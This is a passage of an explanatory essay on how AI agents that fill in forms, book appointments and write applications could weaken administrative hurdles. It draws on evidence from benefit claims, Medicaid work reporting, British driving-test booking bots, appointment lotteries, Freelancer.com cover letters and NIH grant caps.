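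The people who responded were less needy than those who had enrolled without prompting. They qualified for smaller benefits, had fewer hospital visits and chronic illnesses, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their first language. The ordeal theory predicts this when hassle falls. But Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found signs that people underestimated what they would get, and that needier people underestimated it more, which fits the behavioural account. About 70% of people who got a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did, so both kinds of outreach missed many of the people with the strongest claims.

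Deshpande and Li studied the reverse case, where claiming became harder. The Social Security Administration, which runs the main US disability benefits, closed 118 of the local offices that help people apply. Staff in these offices don't decide whether someone is disabled, so a closure made applying harder without changing the medical standard. Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later.

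After the closures, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16%. That was 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals per zip code each quarter. These figures imply that about half of all applicants normally succeeded, while nearly four-fifths of the missing applications would have been approved. The difference may be slightly exaggerated, since some people may have applied without help and failed because their paperwork was incomplete. The closures most affected people with little education, low past earnings and moderately severe conditions, and the effects lasted for at least two years.

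The nearest open office was on average ten minutes further away by car, but Deshpande and Li attributed only 4% of the fall in applications to the extra driving. They attributed 54% to crowding at the remaining offices, which affected people who phoned as well as those who visited, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. People on the verge of applying behaved as if an hour of their time was worth $100, which is hard to explain by lost wages.

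Deshpande and Li estimated that the closures cost society $5.40 for every dollar they saved. That estimate uses the government's definition of who is disabled enough to deserve help. When they counted only people with the most severe conditions as deserving, the closures did more good than harm. Some of the disagreement about ordeals is therefore about how generous a benefit should be.

### Why the results differ

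The Indonesian result may not be due to hassle alone, because the application procedure also gave poor households missing from the government's lists a chance to come forward. The random variation in distance is a purer test of hassle, and the longer trips did not improve the sorting. Together, the two comparisons suggest that it is useful to let people apply but not to make them travel further.

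The kind of work also matters. Exchanging a voucher for chlorine is a simple errand that takes a few minutes, so a parent's willingness to do it may show how much they want the chlorine. A disability claim involves medical records, a work history and detailed forms about medication and daily life, so the ability to finish one without help depends much more on education and health.

The effect of a hassle also depends on which applicants are close to giving up. People with very severe disabilities may persist, or have relatives who persist for them, which may be why the office closures had more effect on people with moderately severe conditions. In Pennsylvania, the people who enrolled because of a letter were healthier and a little better off, while needier people may have faced obstacles that neither a letter nor a phone line could remove. Lowering a barrier helps the people who were already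 close to getting past it, and they may not be the people it harms most.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define good targeting. Deshpande and Li measured the share of applicants who met the programme's standard. By that measure, the Pennsylvania outreach didn't change targeting, because about 75% of applications succeeded in each of the three groups. Targeting looks worse only because Finkelstein and Notowidigdo asked how poor and ill the new recipients were. The new recipients were less needy than the others, but most were entitled to the money.

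### What an agent can take over

Scholars of public administration divide the trouble of dealing with government into learning, compliance and psychological costs. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matched each kind to things AI agents can do. The last column of the table adds what an agent would probably leave to the claimant.

| Burden | What it involves | What an agent can do | What is left |
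|---|---|---|---|
| Learning costs | Discovering that a benefit exists, understanding the rules, working out whether one qualifies | Watch for entitlements, explain the rules in plain language, compare them with the user's records | Giving the agent access to those records |
| Compliance costs | Filling in forms, using official websites, finding documents, meeting deadlines | Write the answers, navigate the site, attach the evidence, track deadlines and send replies | Checking the answers, attending in person |
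| Psychological costs | Repeating one's story, not knowing what happens next, demeaning treatment | Remember the whole case, check its progress, handle refusals and follow-up calls | Shame about claiming, fear of a mistake |

These burdens sort people differently, so removing one may do less damage than removing another. Learning costs are the hardest to defend as a way of sorting applicants. Someone who has never heard of a benefit can't weigh it against the trouble of applying, so their failure to apply doesn't show how much they need it. Compliance costs are closer to the kind of sorting Nichols and Zeckhauser had in mind, although they select for literacy and organisation as well as motivation. A demeaning interview might put off someone with other means of support, but it might equally put off a poor person who is proud or frightened of officials.

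An agent that only told people what they were entitled to would leave most of the compliance burden in place. In Pennsylvania, the letter alone nearly doubled enrolment. But most users will probably want the agent to fill in the form too, and a company that sells agents has little reason to leave that out.

### Early signs in benefit claims

People already use AI for this kind of work. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini involve help with government, a category much broader than benefits. They collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a rise in the number or complexity of requests to AI. Nine of these concerned benefits and social protection. In almost all of the 84 cases, people used a chatbot to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves.

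The collection includes only cases where someone blamed AI, so it can't show how much AI increased claims. It also doesn't show whether the new claimants are needy. In one entry, on temporary disability benefit in Brazil, requests became more complex rather than more numerous. A longer claim might contain evidence an official needs, or it might only take longer to read.

Personal agents could now go further, and a free one such as Meta's Muse should help claimants who have little money. Claimants still need a phone, a connected email account and enough confidence to let software handle their records. In Pennsylvania, a free phone call was enough to get expert help, but most people never made it. This suggests that the first people to use an agent for benefits will be those who were already fairly close to applying. Errors are also a risk, since a wrong income figure in a claim can lead to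 a refusal or a demand for repayment.

### Medicaid work reporting

The United States will soon test the effects of paperwork on a very large scale. A 2025 law requires many adults on Medicaid to work or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or study at least half-time (PBS News, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements*, 2026). States will check this when people apply and when they review eligibility, which they must now do at least twice a year (Stanford Health Policy, *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*, 2026). The rule starts on 1 January 2027 and covers 43 states, counting the District of Columbia (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Tracking Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Some people are exempt, including those whose medical conditions seriously limit their ability to work.

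Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that a work requirement could sort people. Having to report the work is a separate burden, and it also falls on people who meet the requirement or are exempt from it. Nebraska started early, and *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules* (Wernau, Levi and Gorenstein, 2026) reported that the state's Medicaid director expected about 200 people to lose coverage on 1 August 2026. By November, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) had attributed the losses there mainly to paperwork. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) described a cancer patient who was told he had lost his coverage. A single case doesn't establish a pattern, but an ordeal that sorted people well would keep someone like him in the programme.

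The federal government doesn't defend the paperwork as a filter. Dan Brillman, a federal official quoted in Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026), said that nobody should need to hunt for documents when a state can confirm from data that they are working or exempt. The budget may still rely on the paperwork, though. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the policy will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune. The paperwork helps produce the expected savings if they depend on some eligible people failing to send in their documents.

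An agent could collect payslips, add up the hours, send the report each month and respond to a warning letter before the deadline, but it can't do the 80 hours of work. Delegation would therefore remove the reporting burden and leave the work requirement in force. An agent that reports real work helps the Medicaid rule serve its purpose, whereas a car that moves itself defeats the purpose of the two-hour parking limit. The obvious danger is reports of invented work. States can check wages against payroll data, but hours of volunteering at a church or food bank are much harder to verify.

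Six state agencies had also committed to using AI for these checks by September 2026, and 21 more were considering it, according to Stanford Health Policy's summary of an article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy. Mello and Nagireddy think AI is well suited to reading a scanned payslip and approving clear cases, but not to deciding whether someone is too ill to work, which takes judgment. Personal agents have similar limits. They would help most with the payslips of people in steady jobs, whose wages the state could often look up anyway, and least with the messy medical histories of people too ill to work.

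On 13 November the federal government let states delay the penalties under Medicaid's work requirements. States have until 11 December to accept the offer. Those that do will start checking in January whether people meet the requirements, but will not remove anyone for failing them until July 2027. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) notes that many people who can't navigate the rules will keep their coverage in the meantime. The delay also gives these states a rare chance to find out whom the hassle of proving eligibility would have excluded. People who fail to prove that they qualify will still be enrolled, so officials can compare a list of their names with wage and medical records before anyone loses insurance.

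## Queues and appointments when software does the waiting

A driving-test centre can give the same number of tests each week regardless of how easy they are to book. If more people want a test than can have one, the booking procedure determines who waits and who goes without, and the oldest such procedure is a queue.

### What a place in the queue costs

Barzel (1974), in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting*, treated the time people spend in a queue as a price. Suppose an office hands out 100 free appointments every Monday morning. Several hundred people want one, and each of them would pay $60 for it and values an hour at $15. If the wait were only an hour, people would spend $15 worth of time to get an appointment worth $60 to them, so more would come, and they would come earlier. The wait stops growing at four hours, when the time spent is worth $60 and nobody gains by arriving sooner.

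The 100 people who get the appointments have then spent $6,000 worth of time in the queue, which nobody else receives, and are no better off than those who stayed at home. If the office had charged each of them $60 instead, it would have the $6,000 and could spend it on more appointments.

In practice people differ both in how much they want the appointment and in what an hour is worth to them. If *v* is the value of the appointment and *w* the value of an hour, the longest wait a person will accept is *v* divided by *w*. Here are four people who want two appointments:

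| Person | Value of appointment (*v*) | Value of an hour (*w*) | Longest wait (*v*/*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner | $60 | $10 | 6 hours |
| Nurse | $150 | $30 | 5 hours |
| Student | $36 | $9 | 4 hours |
| Consultant | $90 | $30 | 3 hours |

The wait settles at about four hours, just long enough for the student to give up, and the pensioner and the nurse get the appointments. At a price of $70, the nurse and the consultant would get them. Queuing favours people who lose little by waiting, though the nurse gets an appointment because she wants it so much. Poor people are not always in the favoured group, since a poor parent with two jobs may have no spare hours.

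In spring 1980, petrol price controls let some American motorists choose between queuing for cheap petrol and paying more elsewhere without waiting. Deacon and Sonstelie (1985), in *Rationing by waiting and the value of time*, used this as a natural experiment, one that researchers did not set up. Each driver's choice puts a limit on what an hour is worth to them. Someone who waits 15 minutes to save $3 behaves as if an hour is worth less than $12, while someone who drives on behaves as if it is worth more.

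A later paper on petrol price controls, *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* (Deacon and Sonstelie, 1989), estimated the total waste. Because drivers had to queue, they bought more petrol on each visit, which made sense individually but added to the waste for everyone. Together with the time spent queuing, this used up the equivalent of 116% of the money that the controls transferred from sellers to drivers. On that estimate, drivers as a group would have been better off paying the full price.

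### When waiting is free

An agent that keeps refreshing a booking page uses almost none of its user's time. In the table, *w* falls to nearly zero, so all four people will wait as long as it takes. That saves a lot of hours, but there are still only two appointments, and the wait no longer decides who gets them.

On a first-come, first-served website, places go to the fastest users. Making it easier to compete on speed may just make everyone faster. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* applied Barzel's reasoning to settlers who raced one another for free land. It used data on more than 73,000 homestead claims and found that when racing became easier, people raced faster, and racing still used up some of the land's value to them.

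If all the agents are equally fast, a person's chance of getting a slot depends on how many agents they run. Suppose 200 people each use one agent to try for 20 slots, and luck decides who gets them, so each person has a 10% chance. Someone who secretly runs ten agents raises their chance of getting at least one slot to about 64%. Once everybody runs ten, each person's chance returns to 10%, and the website has to handle 2,000 agents instead of 200.

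The third possibility is that a reseller takes the slots and sells them to whoever will pay most. This brings back a money price, but the reseller collects the money instead of the office.

People have long paid others to stand in line for them, but the practice has limits. If the consultant in the table hires someone at $12 an hour, the four-hour wait costs $48, and she gets an appointment she would otherwise have given up. Someone still spends four hours waiting, however, and a line-stander can hold only one place at a time. People can also be reluctant to sell their places. In a field experiment reported in *A Market for Time (2003)*, a stranger offered people in a queue up to $10 to be let in. Most agreed, and more did so when the offer was higher, but only a few took the money.

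A business can escape these limits by using a booking bot to hold hundreds of slots under different names. Using a personal agent to book one slot for its own user seems less objectionable, but millions of people could have such agents, and booking sites may struggle to tell them from resellers' bots.

### British driving tests

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests in Great Britain, charges £62 for a weekday test. It could not provide about 1.1 million tests during the pandemic, and demand has grown since. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) found that the average wait rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. The wait is measured by how far ahead a learner must look before at least 10% of tests are free, so it is a poor guide to how long any one learner waits.

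Two kinds of business grew out of the shortage. Cancellation checkers use bots to find tests that other learners have given up, then alert a client or change the client's booking. Resellers use learners' licence numbers to book tests in bulk, and some buyers have reportedly paid up to £500.

The booking system needed a genuine licence number but did not check who was typing it in. A reseller's customer booked any test they could find, and the reseller then swapped that booking with one the reseller held. DVSA had allowed swaps so that instructors could put forward whichever pupil was most ready. Swaps rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, or 17% of all tests. Some learners had more than 100 swaps in their name.

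Requests passing through DVSA's bot protection, one indicator of bot activity, rose from around 10 million a day in September 2024 to around 50 million a day in September 2025. Bot developers got past one important new defence within a day.

Some learners also began booking a test before their first lesson, expecting to be ready by the test date. Others booked at any centre with a free slot and planned to move the test closer to home later. In September 2025, learners with a test booked in Inverness lived an average of 133 kilometres away, compared with 13 kilometres for West Wickham in London. A few may have been students living away from home, but many of these bookings were speculative and took slots from local learners.

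The government tightened the rules in stages during 2026, as its guidance *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* explains. Since 31 March, a learner can change a booking only twice, down from six. Since 12 May, only the learner may book or manage the test, and nobody may use an unofficial service to scan for free slots. Since 9 June, learners can move a test only to one of the three nearest centres or back to the centre they first chose. Booking a test for someone else is illegal, though a friend may help if they are with the learner at the time.

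These rules apply even to an agent that books one test for its own user. DVSA told instructors in *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) that apps, bots and automated services all breach the booking system's terms, and it made no exception for personal use. It is less clear whether an agent's booking would also break the law, because the learner asked for the booking and will take the test.

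DVSA suspends a learner's online access for 12 months when it sees activity that "does not look like normal personal use", according to its *Driving test booking*. Suspended learners can still book by phone. *DVSA announces major crackdown on driving test booking misuse across UK* (driveJohnson's, 2026) relays a driving school's account that, by 12 June 2026, DVSA had suspended 4,034 accounts and cancelled 450 tests booked with payment cards linked to many other bookings. In Theory Test Pro's *Locked out*, the Driving Instructors Association objected that the guidance does not explain how much searching separates an anxious learner from a bot.

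The early results are mixed. DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) reported that the share of appointments still open rose from 7.7% at the end of March to 11.8% at the end of July, while the median time between booking a test and taking it rose from 9.0 to 11.1 weeks. DVSA had expected the longer wait because it was closing the unofficial routes to earlier tests. The new rules can't explain all of the extra availability, since DVSA had 157 more examiners than a year before and carried out a record 197,295 tests in July. By October the median wait was 10.3 weeks, according to DVSA's *Driving test appointments*.

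The same page tells learners who want an earlier test to keep checking the website, though anyone who searches too often may be locked out for a while. Most centres have no waiting list, and DVSA cannot send alerts when a test becomes free. The agency's ban on bots has brought back the inconvenience of checking by hand, so earlier tests go to people with the time and patience to keep looking. That is easier for a student with free afternoons than for a nurse on a ward.

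DVSA has a practical reason to fear personal agents. Roughly 600,000 tests were booked in September 2025, based on the National Audit Office's figure that the 32,660 still open were 5% of the total. If a tenth of those learners had an agent that checked once a minute while the site was open, from 6 a.m. to 11.40 p.m., the agents would send more than 60 million requests a day, none of them from resellers. The system handled about 50 million requests on a typical day that month and 94 million on its busiest day.

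A ban also affects people who can't easily book for themselves. DVSA plans to let some learners who need extra support appoint a person to deal with the agency for them, but has not yet settled the details.

Ireland may face the same choice. In *Minister warns booking driving tests through third-party apps is creating a backlog*, Clarke (2026) reported complaints in August about apps that charge for a service the road safety authority offers for free.

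### Concert tickets and restaurant tables

American law on ticket bots is narrower than the British rule. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It forbids bypassing the technical controls a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or rules on the order of buying. It also forbids reselling tickets obtained that way if the reseller took part in the bypass or should have known about it.

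The Act does not forbid software from buying tickets. An agent that waits in the same online queue as everyone else and buys one ticket for its user is probably within the law. If the agent bypasses a check that the seller uses to protect the queue, it may break the law, even if the user wants only one ticket and plans to use it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act along with the states, brought its first cases in January 2021 against three ticket brokers in New York. In August 2025 it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that the company had used thousands of accounts to get past Ticketmaster's limits and had bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year. The next month the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, partly for allegedly helping brokers evade those limits. The allegations concern large-scale buying and reselling,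 rather than one person using an agent to buy one seat.

New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, signed in December 2024, addresses only the resale of reservations. It bars third-party services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. The Act probably doesn't apply to a diner's own agent that books a table in the diner's name, because the agent does none of these things. A company that charged specifically for getting clients into fully booked restaurants would be at greater risk of violating the Act.

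Banning resale doesn't stop agents from booking faster than people can. If every table at a popular restaurant goes within a second of release, diners without an agent lose out even when nobody resells a reservation.

### Drawing lots

*How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to remove the advantage of booking faster than others. The idea came from a problem at German consulates. In Beirut in 2014, many Syrian refugees sought visas to study in Germany or join their families there. Appointments were free but were taken almost as soon as they became available, and many of the people who had supposedly booked them never arrived. Resellers charged up to $500 for an appointment at the consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai.

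The German Foreign Office tried adding appointments, handing the work to private firms, allocating some slots by email, and waiting before it reopened cancelled ones, but the resellers were still operating in 2019. Hakimov and colleagues found that people also resold visa appointments at the American consulate in Chennai and hospital appointments in China, the latter for up to 50 times their official price.

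Resellers booked slots at the consulates under invented names as soon as the slots appeared. When a customer paid, the reseller cancelled the invented booking and rebooked the slot in the customer's real name before anyone else could take it. The booking therefore matched the customer's identity documents when the consulate checked them.

The alternative works in three steps:

1. People apply over a set period, such as a day. It makes no difference whether they apply in the morning or the afternoon.
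2. In the evening, the system allocates all the open slots. If there are too many applicants, it draws lots.
3. If somebody cancels, the slot goes into the next day's draw.

Hakimov, Heller and colleagues call this a batch system in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (2021 version).

A lottery removes the reseller's profit because it gives customers no reason to pay. Suppose 400 people apply for 100 slots, so each has a 25% chance. A reseller who enters a customer's name gets that customer the same 25% chance they could have had for free. If the reseller also enters 600 invented names, those names can expect to win about 60 slots, but the slots are useless, and every real applicant's chance falls to 10%, including the customer's. If the reseller cancels one of these slots, it goes into the next draw, where the customer has the same chance as everyone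 else.

The system needs both the draw and the identity check. Without the check, the reseller could sell the 60 slots as they are. With only the check, it could still charge for speed by booking in customers' names, as cancellation checkers did with British driving tests.

Hakimov and colleagues tested this in a laboratory, with participants playing resellers and appointment seekers. Every participant tried both first come, first served and a lottery, with low and high demand. Resellers kept entering the market and making money only under first come, first served with high demand. Under the lottery, fewer than 20% of them entered in the final round, and they made no profit. Appointment seekers were better off with the lottery at both levels of demand. They also often refused to buy from a reseller even when the price was below what the slot was worth to them, perhaps to discourage resellers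 from charging so much. Desperate visa applicants may be less willing to hold out, so a real black market could be more profitable than the laboratory one.

A lottery also works better than a ban when people use personal agents. An agent sends one application a day and gains nothing by sending it earlier, so the constant refreshing stops and the office doesn't need to work out whether a person or a program filled in the form.

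### Where a lottery falls short

Anyone who can enter a lottery more than once still has an advantage. An agent might apply for its user under several spellings of the same name, with the same effect as when one person ran ten agents. British driving tests have some protection because each licence number can hold only one booking at a time. But resellers have used real learners' licence numbers, so they could enter those in the draw and swap any test they won with a paying customer. A swap avoids the next draw. DVSA now makes both learners confirm a swap on the phone at the same time, and it would need to keep that rule or end swaps if it introduced a lottery.

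A lottery also gives urgent applicants no better chance than anyone else. With a 25% chance each day, applicants need four draws on average, but about one in 18 will still have no appointment after ten. Somebody who needs a visa for a funeral next week could at least have joined a physical queue at four in the morning. An office could set some slots aside for urgent cases, though staff would have to decide which cases qualify. It could also improve people's chances each time they lose, but agents would then start entering draws months early to build up losses.

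Even so, a lottery may do better than the queue it replaces. In the table's example of four people and two appointments, the queue gives the slots to people who value them at $210 in total, but they spend $160 worth of time getting them, which leaves $50 of benefit. A lottery picks two people at random, who value the slots at $168 in total on average, and no time is lost. Charging money would give the slots to people who value them at $240 in total, though part of that would go to the office. The queue sorts people better than the lottery does, but in this example the better sorting adds $42 of value and takes $160 worth of time.

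Free entry to a lottery encourages people to apply before they know whether they can use the slot. In 2024–25, British learner drivers cancelled 84,901 tests on the booking system and failed to turn up for another 52,054. A lottery can reuse a cancelled test if there is time for another draw. If someone cancels a morning test at nine the night before, the evening draw has already happened, but a first-come, first-served site could still give the test to anyone who was looking. The office could hold hourly draws in the last few days before an appointment, and a fast computer would still have no advantage over a slow one.

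Restaurants have a harder problem because no licence number connects one diner's bookings. An agent could hold tables at three restaurants until its user chose one at five o'clock, leaving the other two trying to fill a table for that evening. Neither New York's law nor a lottery at each restaurant would prevent this. But the agent could also cancel as soon as its user's plans changed, which people often forget to do. Its effect on empty tables therefore depends on whether it books more than its user needs.

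## Effort as a sign of interest or quality

A lottery suits a driving-test centre because the centre has no reason to prefer some learners over others. An employer with one vacancy has to guess from the applications who would do the job well. A careful cover letter used to be a reasonable clue, partly because people who were unsuited to the job or barely interested in it seldom bothered to write one.

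Economists call such a letter a costly signal, meaning an act that reveals something about the sender because other senders would not find it worth doing. With an ordeal, such as a long benefit form, people sort themselves by whether they finish, and an official can pay everyone who does. A costly signal works only if someone reads it and uses it to choose. Removing an ordeal therefore brings in more applicants, while removing a signal makes the reader's choices worse even if the number of applicants stays the same.

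### When effort separates applicants

The theory goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence, and most later work on it has concerned education. Galdin and Silbert applied it to job applications in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). Any applicant can improve their chances by putting in more effort, but this is easier for able applicants, so only they find it worthwhile.

Suppose an applicant gains $40 on average if the employer takes them for a strong candidate. A strong candidate knows the work and can write a page about the employer's problem in an hour, at a cost of $20. A weak candidate has to look everything up, so the same page costs $60. Only the strong candidate writes it. If *b* is the gain from seeming strong, the letter separates the two when:

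strong candidate's cost < *b* < weak candidate's cost

If a chatbot cuts both costs by 90%, they fall to $2 and $6. The weak candidate still pays three times as much, but $6 is well below $40, so both candidates write the letter. The employer could respond by asking for a seven-page letter, which would cost them $14 and $42, and again only the strong candidate would write it. But somebody would have to read all those pages, and software can write seven pages for little more than the cost of one.

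Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong and the employer interviews ten. When letters are handwritten and only the strong applicants send good ones, all ten interviews go to strong applicants. When all 100 send a good letter and the employer picks at random, about two of the ten will be strong. A strong applicant's chance of an interview falls from 50% to 10%, and a weak one's rises from zero to 10%.

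Effort can also show interest, even if the task is equally hard for everyone. An applicant may find it worthwhile to spend an evening writing for a job they badly want, but not for one they would probably turn down. The economist Judd Kessler, whose article is in Narayanan's list of lost frictions, describes good writing in a cover letter as a signal of quality and tailoring as a signal of interest. Now that AI makes both easy, he thinks employers expect a tailored letter, so it no longer makes an applicant stand out.

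### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where businesses post short jobs, such as fixing a website, and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. On 19 April 2023, without advance notice, it gave some members a button that wrote the letter for them. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than 5 million letters for over 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, sent between January and September 2023.

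Only members on certain paid plans got the button, and employers could not see who had it. Cui and colleagues could therefore compare how results changed for freelancers with and without access. GPT-4 complicates the comparison because OpenAI had released it a month earlier and anyone could pay to use it. The comparison assumes that GPT-4's effect on the two groups had stabilized by the time the button appeared.

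They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's distinctive words matched those in the job post. The measure is crude, since a letter can score well by repeating the post. But before the button existed, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher had about a 17% better chance of winning the job.

Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers with access tried the button, and it produced 16.8% of all letters sent after the launch. Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of those letters within a minute of clicking. Using the button raised the tailoring of letters by 1.31 standard deviations.

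The effect on callbacks, in which an employer contacts an applicant for a private chat, is less certain. Access to the button raised the callback rate by 5.2%, or about 0.4 percentage points. For letters written with it, the estimated rise was 44%. Narayanan's list gives 51%, from an earlier version of the paper. In their November 2026 revision, Cui and colleagues call the callback result only suggestive, because it could disappear if the two groups were already diverging.

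The evidence about what happened to the signal is stronger. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51.8%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The change came within the first month. The link weakened most, by 70%, for letters written with the button, but it also weakened by 36% for letters written without it, some of which may have come from GPT-4. Even so, freelancers who still wrote their own letters probably benefited less from the effort, because employers couldn't tell who had made it.

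Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring by 51%, compared with 28.5% for first-time employers. Employers also began to rely more on a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, and the link between that score and callbacks strengthened by 22%. This favours people who already have a work history on the site, because someone looking for a first job there can't make up for having no history by writing a better letter.

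Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many freelancers completed, or what they earned. Freelancer limits how often its members can apply, from six times a month on a free account to 100 on the plan that included the button. These limits may be why the number of applications didn't jump. The site is a useful test because the signal weakened there without a large increase in applications, which would have made the effect of the weaker signal harder to isolate.

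### Who loses when letters stop informing

Galdin and Silbert also used data from Freelancer, but to study which workers would lose out. They had a language model rate how well each letter addressed the job, and used click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent writing it. Before chatbots were common, improving a letter by one standard deviation raised a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Better letters generally took more effort, and freelancers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job.

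Once chatbots were widely used, employers were willing to pay much less for a well-tailored letter, and such letters no longer predicted who would finish the job. Among letters written with Freelancer's own tool, those that took more effort were on average less tailored.

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before chatbots and then removed letters from the model, so freelancers could compete only on price and track record. Employers in the model then hired freelancers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%.

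Able freelancers lose because they tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better-paid work to turn down. A good letter used to justify their higher prices, and without that signal, less able freelancers undercut them. Workers as a group end up 4% worse off, even after counting the time they save on writing. Employers get worse work but pay less for it, and end up very slightly better off. If this is right, employers on such a site have little reason to pay for a replacement signal, although able freelancers would benefit from one.

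Two differences may explain why wages fall by 5% in the simulation when Cui and colleagues saw no change in pay. The simulation makes letters completely useless, whereas employers still relied on them to some extent in 2023. Cui and colleagues also had no direct measure of ability, so able freelancers could have been losing work to weaker ones without any change in the averages.

Reviews may be a poor substitute for letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a freelancer's visible record explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. However, they infer ability partly from the effort freelancers put into their letters, so the estimate depends on that effort being a good guide to ability.

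### Able people who write badly

The Freelancer data suggest that something worth keeping has been lost, even if most cover letters were junk, because letters there helped employers find people who would finish the job. But Galdin and Silbert put the correlation between letter quality and ability at 0.55, so ability accounted for only about 30% of the variation in letter quality. Luck and skill at writing English probably explain some of the rest.

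Many good programmers may still have written bad letters. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* defends using AI to help people like them write. Rich applicants have long had other people to polish their letters, and many scientists whose first language is not English have had to pay for help with their papers. AI gives everyone that help. The essay objects to using AI to lie about one's identity or experience.

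Cui and colleagues cite two other studies with different results. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found that help with writing, mainly spelling and grammar, improved jobseekers' chances of being hired without making employers any less satisfied. If poor spelling had been a sign of poor work, employers should have been less satisfied. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, however, found in an experiment that generative AI can make screening less accurate.

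These results are compatible because a spelling checker improves what an applicant has already written, so the letter still shows whether they understood the job, whereas the Freelancer button could write a letter for someone who had not read the post. The button improved tailoring most for people who had previously written generic letters, but nobody knows how many of them were able programmers with poor English and how many were sending everyone the same letter.

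The gain to able people who write badly may also be temporary, because a good letter helps them only while employers still pay attention to letters. If employers turn to reviews instead, able freelancers with a long record will do well anyway, but a good letter will do little for those without a record.

### More applications than people can read

Most employers don't limit applications as Freelancer does. LinkedIn reported in 2025 that applications had risen by 45% in a year. Cui and colleagues say this rise is widely attributed in large part to generative AI. Narayanan cites an industry report that put applications at about 11,000 a minute in July 2025.

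A weaker signal can increase the number of applications. In the example with 100 applicants, a strong candidate with a 50% chance of an interview needs to apply for two jobs to expect one interview, but needs to apply for ten if the chance falls to 10%. If everyone sends five times as many applications, each employer gets 500 for the same ten interviews, and the chance drops to 2%. An agent that finds vacancies and submits the forms makes it easy to keep sending more applications.

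AI-generated research papers are flooding AI conferences, according to Schneier on Security. For 2027, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, will accept no more than 20 submissions from any author, and only one from people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. Like Freelancer's employers, ICLR is using past work as evidence of quality, which again puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

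A conference could instead replace the lost effort with a different deterrent. If it published every submission under its authors' names, a weak paper could embarrass them and a strong one would reflect well on them, so the policy would again discourage weak papers more than strong ones. The conference could also test whether an author understands the work by asking for a video explanation, though the author could read out one that AI wrote.

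### Grant applications to NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, relied on the work of writing a grant application to limit how many its reviewers had to read. In a notice, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. For deadlines from 25 September 2025, it accepts no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, and this cap remains in force. It also refuses to consider applications that AI has substantially developed. One university, UCSF, enforces this second rule by making its researchers certify that the ideas are their own and that AI did not substantially develop the application (*NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*).

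A cap on applications can restore part of the signal. A scientist who has used five of her six allowed applications must decide which idea deserves the last one, so reviewers can learn something from her choice. But a scientist who planned to apply only twice gives up nothing by adding a third, weaker application. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, so the cap affects few people. It stops one person from sending 40 applications, but the total can still rise if many people each send one more.

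The number of NIH applications has kept rising. In September 2026, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reported a record 33,640 applications for the funding round that ended in May. More than 35,000 were already under review for the January 2027 round, before most small-business applications had arrived. To handle the volume, most review panels now discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of about half. The middle third can still win funding, based on their written reviews alone.

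AI may not be the main cause of the increase in applications. A government shutdown in autumn 2025 left a backlog of review meetings. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) also found that the number of awards fell in both 2025 and 2026, and scientists who fail to get a grant have good reason to apply again. The totals don't show how much of the increase comes from people who would not have applied without AI.

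### Bug reports to curl

AI's role is clearer in the case of curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. The project used to pay bounties for finding security flaws. Finding one took a lot of skilled work, so a detailed report was a fairly good sign that someone had done that work.

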